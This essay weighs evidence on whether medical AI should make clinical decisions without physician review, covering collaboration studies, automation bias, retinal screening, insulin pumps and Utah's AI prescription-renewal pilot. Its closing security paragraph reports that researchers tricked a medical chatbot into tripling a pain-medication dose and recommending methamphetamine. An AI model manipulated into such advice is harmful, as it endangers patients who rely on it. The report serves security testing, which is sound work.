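In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA that physicians will soon make AI's decisions worse. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. The other two have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a good reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

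*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* starts from the premise that LLMs already rival or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises some of the evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges gave Google's AMIE system favourable ratings 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for human physicians. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, versus more than 56 days under standard care.

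Unlike most of this evidence, the insulin trial involved real patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that without evidence from real-world medicine, the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge this gap and blame it partly on the lack of rules on liability and payment, which makes real-world studies hard to run.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* raises a related objection from the history of quality improvement in medicine. Hospitals have long measured processes, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, because they are easier to measure than outcomes. Some of those processes turned out to have little to do with whether patients got better. Most of the essay's evidence also concerns processes. I would add that the objection applies equally to much of the evidence for physicians.

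The essay's choice of evidence is also somewhat inconsistent. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But the essay's main evidence about people working with AI comes from experiments published before July 2023, most of which didn't involve a chatbot.

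The next premise is that the gap will widen because AI keeps improving while physicians lose skills by relying on it. AI's improvement is hard to dispute, but the evidence that physicians lose skills is mixed.

The essay then argues that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that when AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The bottom row of the table above supports this if doctors wrongly change more than about one in 2,000 correct outputs. The formula doesn't support the essay's broader claim, because a physician who is worse than the AI can still be a useful reviewer. Whether physicians usually are useful reviewers is an empirical question.

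The essay's conclusion is that keeping people "in (or on) the loop" is likely to make AI's performance worse, and that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some clinical workflows, maybe many, by 2030. The words "or on" go beyond the evidence, because in more than 95% of the systems in the essay's main source, a person made the final decision in each case. A person on the loop only monitors results and can switch the tool off. That person does not overrule individual correct decisions, so those experiments are very little evidence about this kind of oversight.

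### Experiments on people and AI together

The essay's main source is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

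| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People usually make better decisions with AI, but when the AI is better than the person, adding the person usually makes the result worse. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found positive results in 76 of 87 health care studies that compared people using AI with people alone. This is a good reason to give physicians AI, but that comparison doesn't show whether a hospital should have a physician review an AI's decisions.

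Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The formula implies that the people reviewing the AI's bird answers must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, even if they never spoiled a correct answer. On the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers, even if they never fixed a wrong one. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so nobody could have decided from its accuracy alone whether to add a reviewer.

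The average of −0.54 is a useful warning, but it won't hold in every case. Results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers, not clinicians. Choosing the better of two scores after the experiment also slightly overstates that score when the two are close, because some of the lead is luck. Still, I think that if an AI clearly outperforms a hospital's physicians on a task, the hospital should not assume without evidence that requiring their approval makes decisions safer.

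The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu et al. According to Medical Economics, the review found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone, which does not show that physicians made AI worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* adds that the effects varied with the clinician's expertise and how the work was divided, and that teams seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

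Another of the essay's examples is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, physicians using it scored 76%, and physicians with conventional resources scored 74%. The physicians evidently gained little from the AI. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the same cases to 70 physicians with a version of GPT-4 that compared its answers with theirs and pointed out disagreements. These physicians averaged 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion and 85% when they answered after. The AI alone scored about 90%, which was not significantly higher. Part of the improvement may have come from the physicians' greater experience with chatbots, but a better design appears to prevent much of the loss of accuracy from including a person.

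### Decisions without a correct answer

The formula needs a correct answer, or at least an agreed one, for every case. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians whose commentary appears in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), argue that many treatment decisions don't have one. A trial may favour an operation that an 85-year-old patient doesn't want. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks this patient should accept, and Parsons and Rodman think somebody has to answer for that choice. They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". (Parsons reports no financial interest, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.)

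This objection to autonomous AI is strong for decisions that depend on a patient's goals, but much weaker for renewing levothyroxine at an unchanged dose, where clinicians with the blood results would mostly agree on the right answer. Parsons and Rodman also say that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A physician who clears 200 renewals in ten minutes would not meet that condition, so their argument is better support for fewer, more thoughtful reviews than for having a clinician approve every decision.

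The American Medical Association goes further. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Whyte also doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. A framework the association published with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians responsible for weighing evidence, uncertainty and the patient's preferences. Many patients would probably agree, and their preferences matter. But neither Whyte's remarks nor the framework's list of responsibilities contains an estimate of *c* or *w*. The association also represents physicians, whose work is at stake, just as the Khoslas' investments are.

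### Evidence from clinics and hospitals

Three large studies followed clinicians who used AI with real patients. None included a group in which AI acted alone, so they provide only indirect evidence about autonomous AI.

The most rigorous study is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the care there, to use the electronic record with or without help from an LLM. They treated 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. An independent review found no sign that the AI had made care less safe.

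Ranji cites this trial as a case of better process without better outcomes, because the AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans. The trial is good evidence against expecting a large benefit from AI advice, but it is hard to draw conclusions from it about autonomous AI. An AI acting alone might have done better if the clinical officers ignored good advice, or worse if they stopped bad advice from reaching patients. Treatment failure was also rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

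Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, came closer to measuring how well people filter AI advice. Community health workers at two Nigerian clinics saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after an LLM commented on it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so nobody was exposed to the AI's mistakes. In the visits where the procedure worked properly, the physician later judged both versions without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

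The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said they found the advice helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

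As reviewers, these workers added very little. They had a three-year diploma and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so the result may not apply to doctors. The result doesn't favour autonomy either, because the LLM's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Giving the LLM the symptoms the physician had recorded improved its advice only modestly. The disagreement between the two groups of judges also shows that a plan can look better on paper without suiting the patient better, so a hospital that evaluates an AI by reading its notes could be misled.

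*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists over a longer period, as their large academic health system introduced an AI that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The radiologists read every scan and made the final diagnosis. In the first year they rejected 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They disagreed with only 2% to 3% of its negative results throughout.

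The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right, which would lower *w*, or that they had stopped checking properly, which would lower *c*. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent diagnosis for most patients. Mortality was roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced, but the study did not separate the AI's effect from the many other things that affect mortality. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results and others accepted nearly all of them, so *c* and *w* can vary widely within one hospital.

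The embolism study shows that a hospital can't measure its reviewers' performance once and assume it will stay the same. The study can't establish whether the AI would have been safe without reviewers.

### Why reviewers fail

#### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested automation bias under conditions that should have reduced it. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

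Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Errors were far more frequent than in any tool a hospital should consider, which may have made them easier to notice or lowered scores more. Either way, training clinicians to be critical is not enough to make them reliable reviewers.

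Physicians can sometimes do much better. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis. Its recommendations on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure were better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, at least by a statistical estimate, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

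They then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. The AI's single recommended treatment was the best choice, as judged by a panel of experts, in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions, so by the formula they must have corrected at least 36% of the AI's poor recommendations. Unaided physicians made the best choice in 47.1%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

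The physicians often chose a treatment close but not identical to the AI's, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and did so more often when its advice was poor. One participant reported thinking longer about the patient because it felt as if someone was watching. But the physicians were also more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, whether or not the recommendation was good.

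This experiment is good evidence for keeping physicians in complex sepsis decisions, where the AI's error rate was well above any plausible break-even rate, but not for having them approve routine ones. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each, with no other patients to look after at the same time.

#### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust an algorithm too little. According to the essay, about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even when they know it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among experts. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which an AI outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays. Seeing the AI's output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave it too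 little weight.

Automation bias lowers *c*, and aversion to algorithms raises *w*. The same physician can show both, for instance by accepting a wrong dose that looks familiar and rejecting a correct diagnosis that doesn't. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, will therefore usually improve one number and worsen the other.

#### Boredom

A person reviewing a reliable AI sees few errors. A physician who approves 200 renewals a day would see about four errors a day if the tool is wrong 2% of the time, but only one a week if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. In the second case, a physician who stopped reading the renewals would still be right 99.9% of the time and would probably never hear about the errors. The same may happen to staff who approve requests from software agents.

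Few experiments last long enough to measure boredom. In most of the trials above, clinicians saw about six cases and knew that researchers were studying them, so those trials may well overstate how many errors a reviewer would catch after a year of reviewing.

#### Deskilling

A reviewer has to be able to find the right answer, and may lose that skill if the AI always finds it first. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of clinics in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Once they were using it routinely, they found at least one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this drop as a signal that needs confirming, because the study compared two periods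 and something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between them.

A newer study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

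| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. The odds of finding a polyp fell by 5%, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 18%. This is hard to reconcile with the Polish figures, which imply a fall of about 27%. However, the two studies counted different growths, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did very few colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

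So deskilling is plausible but unproven, even for colonoscopy, and the rate of any decline is unknown. Removing the reviewer would not solve the problem, because doctors who neither make nor review decisions get even less practice at making them. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

### Designs that help the reviewer

An intuitive remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 82 difficult endocrinology cases and an AI called PULSE. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, then revised them after seeing the AI's. Three other specialists and three residents had the AI's answers from the start. PULSE alone was right in 47 cases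 and wrong in 35, so the published results allow an estimate of *c* and *w* for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | AI errors the physician avoided (*c*) | Correct AI answers the physician got wrong (*w*) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician judges first | 0% to 9% | 9% to 21% | 48% to 56% |
| AI's answer available from the start | 9% to 40% | 13% to 43% | 45% to 62% |

Judging first seems to have lowered *w*, but these physicians caught almost none of the AI's errors, and all five scored below the 57% that PULSE achieved alone. The diseases were rare, and junior specialists working without AI were right only about a third of the time, so they were unlikely to be good at spotting its mistakes. The two groups also contained different people. The experiment gives no sign that judging first raised *c*, but it doesn't rule out that judging first sometimes does.

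Other evidence doesn't clearly favour judging first either. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review of 52 studies found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who judged first, seeing the AI's opinion improved these decisions in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

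Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw that hospitals could easily reproduce. Physicians who assessed the case before consulting the AI pasted their answers into it along with the case. Although the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the two opinions are meant to be independent, the software should store the AI's answer before giving the AI the physician's.

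Independent answers are most useful if someone else settles the disagreements. Suppose an AI is wrong about 2% of renewals and a physician about 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong about only 0.1% of renewals, and they would disagree about 6.8%. If a second physician settled nine in ten of those disagreements correctly, the final error rate would be about 0.8%. In practice, their mistakes are usually related, since a missing blood test can mislead both. This arrangement also saves no work, because a physician still judges every case.

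A cheaper option is to keep the reviewer and have a colleague check only the overrides. In the table at the start of this section, the reviewer of an AI with a 2% error rate overrides 296 of 10,000 decisions, 196 of them wrongly. If the colleague judges 90% of these overrides correctly, 90 of the AI's errors stay fixed and only about 20 new ones get through. The error rate falls to 1.3%, compared with 2% for the AI alone and 3% with a single reviewer. These numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that review often fails because nobody checks the reviewer's overrides.

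Warnings can raise *c* by directing attention to doubtful cases. In the trial described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training consulted recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The trial can't separate the effect of the signal from that of the accuracy figure. If the signals are reliable, a hospital could also use them to decide which cases need a physician at all. Rajpurkar proposes a similar approach for X-rays, in which the AI would read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians would read the rest.

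The form of the advice matters too. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians did better with a single recommended treatment than with a list of treatments to avoid, although the researchers had thought that less prescriptive advice might preserve independent judgement. Physicians given the list made the best choice in only 42.9% of decisions. Some physicians who received several options were confused when the AI suggested conflicting treatments with similar confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, so a hospital shouldn't pay much extra for them without evidence from its own staff.

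Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that people and AI will work better together if people can learn. A physician who overrides the refill tool and never sees the next blood test cannot learn whether the override was right. Sending the result back to the physician would take little effort and could improve both *c* and *w*.

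A hospital can estimate both numbers for the levothyroxine tool before relying on its reviewers. Waiting for natural errors would take too long. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 renewals contain only about 20 errors, enough to place a *c* of 50% between roughly 30% and 70%. Planting 100 wrong renewals among the ordinary ones, with a safeguard to stop them reaching the pharmacy, would narrow that range to between 40% and 60%. To estimate *w*, a second clinician could judge the overrides in 5,000 ordinary renewals without knowing which answer came from the tool. The hospital should repeat the exercise after six months, because reviewers may have become less attentive by then.

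## Clinical decisions that AI already makes alone

In a few areas of medicine, AI already makes decisions without a person approving each one. The evidence for these tools is very uneven. Insulin pumps that set their own doses have outperformed manual dosing in randomised trials, whereas there is less than a year of data on the AI that renews prescriptions in Utah, mostly from its maker.

### Diabetic eye screening

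Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can threaten people's sight before they notice anything wrong. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. With an autonomous screening tool, a member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs both retinas, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should come back in a year. If the photographs are too poor, the software prompts staff to retake them, and patients whose eyes it still can't grade also go to a specialist. The software doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases.

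Evaluators usually describe such a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Neither means much alone, because a test that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first of these tools, IDx-DR, in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Measured against grading by a specialist reading centre that had better images, its sensitivity was 87.2%, above the preset target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%. The software could grade 96% of the patients.

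The table applies those results to 1,000 patients in two clinics, one where 20% of patients have the disease and one where 5% do.

| Result | 200 patients have the disease | 50 patients have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 174 | 44 |
| Missed | 26 | 6 |
| Referred unnecessarily | 74 | 88 |
| Correctly cleared | 726 | 862 |

The software is equally accurate in both clinics, but 70% of the referred patients have the disease in the first and only a third do in the second. A clinic therefore needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients before it can predict how many specialist appointments the tool's referrals will require.

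Similar software performed worse in later tests. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee et al., 2021) compared seven commercial algorithms on images from almost 24,000 US veterans. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, so a clinic can't assume that one product's trial results apply to another.

Poor photographs are also more common in some clinics than in the 2018 trial. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses in Thailand used a Google system. It rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months, partly because many clinics could not darken the room properly. Refusing to grade a bad image is safer than guessing, but some patients whose images were rejected then faced a long trip to a hospital, even though their eyes may have been healthy.

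A referral helps only if the patient sees the specialist. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to AI screening at their diabetes clinic or to an ordinary referral for an eye examination. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been screened, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 81 patients in the AI group, 25 had results that warranted a specialist visit, and 16 of them went.

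If the software finds 87% of cases, as it did in adults, and 64% of flagged patients see a specialist, about 56% of patients with the disease get specialist care. Under ordinary referral, even a perfect eye doctor could have helped only the 22% who attended. The AI's main advantage is that it examines people who would otherwise go unexamined, so comparing its accuracy with a specialist's would miss most of the benefit. But nine of the 25 patients who needed an appointment did not attend one, and better software would not have changed that.

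### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it for life. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much can cause seizures or unconsciousness within hours.

In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin estimates the person's glucose, typically every five minutes, and sends the reading to an insulin pump. An algorithm uses recent readings and the insulin already given to predict glucose levels, then raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. The next reading shows whether glucose has moved as expected, and the algorithm adjusts again. At one reading every five minutes, the algorithm makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while the person is asleep, so nobody could approve each one.

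The algorithm controls only the insulin dose, within limits. In most systems the wearer still has to enter meals. If the pump loses the sensor's signal, it sounds an alert and returns to a preset rate, and the wearer or a parent takes over. Most of these algorithms are much simpler than a large language model, with a few known inputs and one output, which makes them easier to test.

The randomised evidence for automated insulin delivery is strong. In the ADAPT trial, Choudhary and colleagues (2022) studied 82 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes who had been injecting insulin several times a day. After six months, HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months, had fallen from 9.0% to 7.3% in the automated group and from 9.1% to 8.9% in the group that continued injections.

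Those who switched also got a pump, which may explain part of the benefit. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown and colleagues, 2019) is a better test of the algorithm, because the comparison group also had pumps and sensors but made most of the dosing decisions themselves. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose, although one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis.

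Almost no other autonomous tool in health care has evidence this good. The trials let the algorithm act, compared it with people making the same decisions, and measured patient outcomes.

Equipment faults can still cause harm on a large scale. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app because it kept crashing and restarting, which drained the connected pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The dosing algorithm had worked as designed. By mid-April, Tandem had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths.

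In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States might give falsely low readings. It had received reports worldwide of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the problem. Many people who wear these sensors dose by hand, so the reports do not measure the danger of automation. The fault is still a particular problem for an automated pump, which would respond to a falsely low reading by holding back insulin. The next reading would not reveal the mistake, because it would come from the same sensor. The pump can correct a bad dose quickly, but only if the sensor's readings are right. A wearer who feels unwell can catch the error with a separate finger-prick test.

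Another kind of tool tells patients with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak et al., 2023), the insulin trial that the JAMA essay cites, tested one on 32 adults. Through a smart speaker at home, the tool asked patients about their glucose and gave them a new dose based on their clinicians' protocol. The median time to the best dose was 15 days with the tool and more than 56 days without it, so at least half of the patients under standard care had not reached their best dose when the eight-week trial ended. Thirteen of the 16 patients who used the tool reached the target for glucose control, compared with four of the 16 who did not.

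The AI's advantage was probably that it was available every day, whereas patients under standard care had to wait for somebody to look at their readings. It was following the clinicians' rules, so it probably did not have better judgement than they did. The trial was far too small to establish safety. Even if none of 16 patients has a severe episode of low glucose, the true rate over eight weeks could be as high as 17%.

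### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah's best-known pilot, an AI service from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewals for $4 each since January 2026. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew 192 drugs, including levothyroxine, for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

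Patients first prove who they are and photograph the label of their current medicine. The software then checks a national prescription database, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can send the renewal to the pharmacy; otherwise a physician takes over. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

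Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic describes the first stage as 250 requests in each group of medicines. The state's list has nine groups, so on that reading the AI would need 2,250 approved requests before it could act alone in all nine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began. Most of the published results therefore describe an AI with a human in the loop.

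#### The first results

Fierce Healthcare reports percentages from the first five months, which the table converts into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
| – first physician wanted more information | 65 |
| – neither the first nor a second physician approved | about 22 |
| AI referred the patient to a physician | 280 |
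| – physician agreed with the referral | 193 |
| – physician thought the referral overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's claim of 97% agreement appears to come from counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. Agreement with the first physician alone was 91%. That figure may be too low, because the second physician usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. But requiring only one of two physicians to approve is a generous rule, especially when both work for the company that makes the tool.

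A bigger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. When they withheld agreement, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. If neither the AI nor the physician had seen a patient's badly abnormal thyroid test, they could agree and both be wrong, so agreement rates of this kind are a poor measure of errors of omission. They also can't be compared with the 7.6% error rate of the English trainees who reissued repeat prescriptions, because the pharmacist who checked those prescriptions had the patients' records.

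Nonalgorithmic, drawing on an investigation published by the Utah radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. That is about a quarter, although the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. Some patients may have given up or gone to a physician, but the published figures don't show the reason for the gap.

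Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both physicians disagreed with the AI. That is just over 2% if they reviewed about 600 renewals, or less than 1% if they reviewed every renewal the AI recommended, perhaps 1,700. Either rate could be better or worse than ordinary practice. The state has only now begun an independent review, by ten volunteer clinicians.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events, but this is weak evidence of safety. English GPs made a severe prescribing or monitoring error in about 18 of every 10,000 prescription items. At that rate, 600 renewals would contain about one severe error, with roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. Many severe errors also cause no harm, or cause it months later. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes that it becomes aware of, but a patient admitted to hospital with a heart rhythm problem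 may not think to tell the company.

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic reports that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, not renewals, and both of the company's founders are among the study's authors. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

#### Objections and the state's reply

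The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state kept the pilot running, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This was a fair answer to the worry about immediate danger, but it did not address what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every refill.

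The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the most careful defence of the pilot, comparing the AI with how people actually renew prescriptions. Covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can give an emergency refill based only on dispensing history. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine, which the memorandum links to an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If the AI has information at least as good as that of the clinician it replaces, requiring full medical records would hold it to a higher standard than people.

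This is the right comparison, but the memorandum has no error rates for either side and acknowledges that national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited. It also acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and past test results matter most in long-term treatment. An emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. It is meant to keep patients supplied until they reach the prescriber, whereas the AI can replace that contact altogether.

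The memorandum is less convincing about the list of drugs. It argues that medical records would add only modest safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, which needs blood tests. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the high blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum itself proposes requiring recent laboratory results. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients about signs of bleeding before every renewal of a blood thinner. These changes are sensible, but none would require the AI to check thyroid test results before renewing levothyroxine.

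The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask patients who decline both to explain why. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, identify the weakness of relying on the AI to escalate cases: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." An AI can refuse a case that looks difficult, but a case may look easy because the AI has not seen the patient's abnormal test result.

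Security is another concern. Researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The Utah service has some separate safeguards. The status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions outside testing that also found potential vulnerabilities, but it concludes that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. A patient who deceives the AI can probably harm only themselves unless they resell the medicine, and the ban on controlled substances limits that risk.

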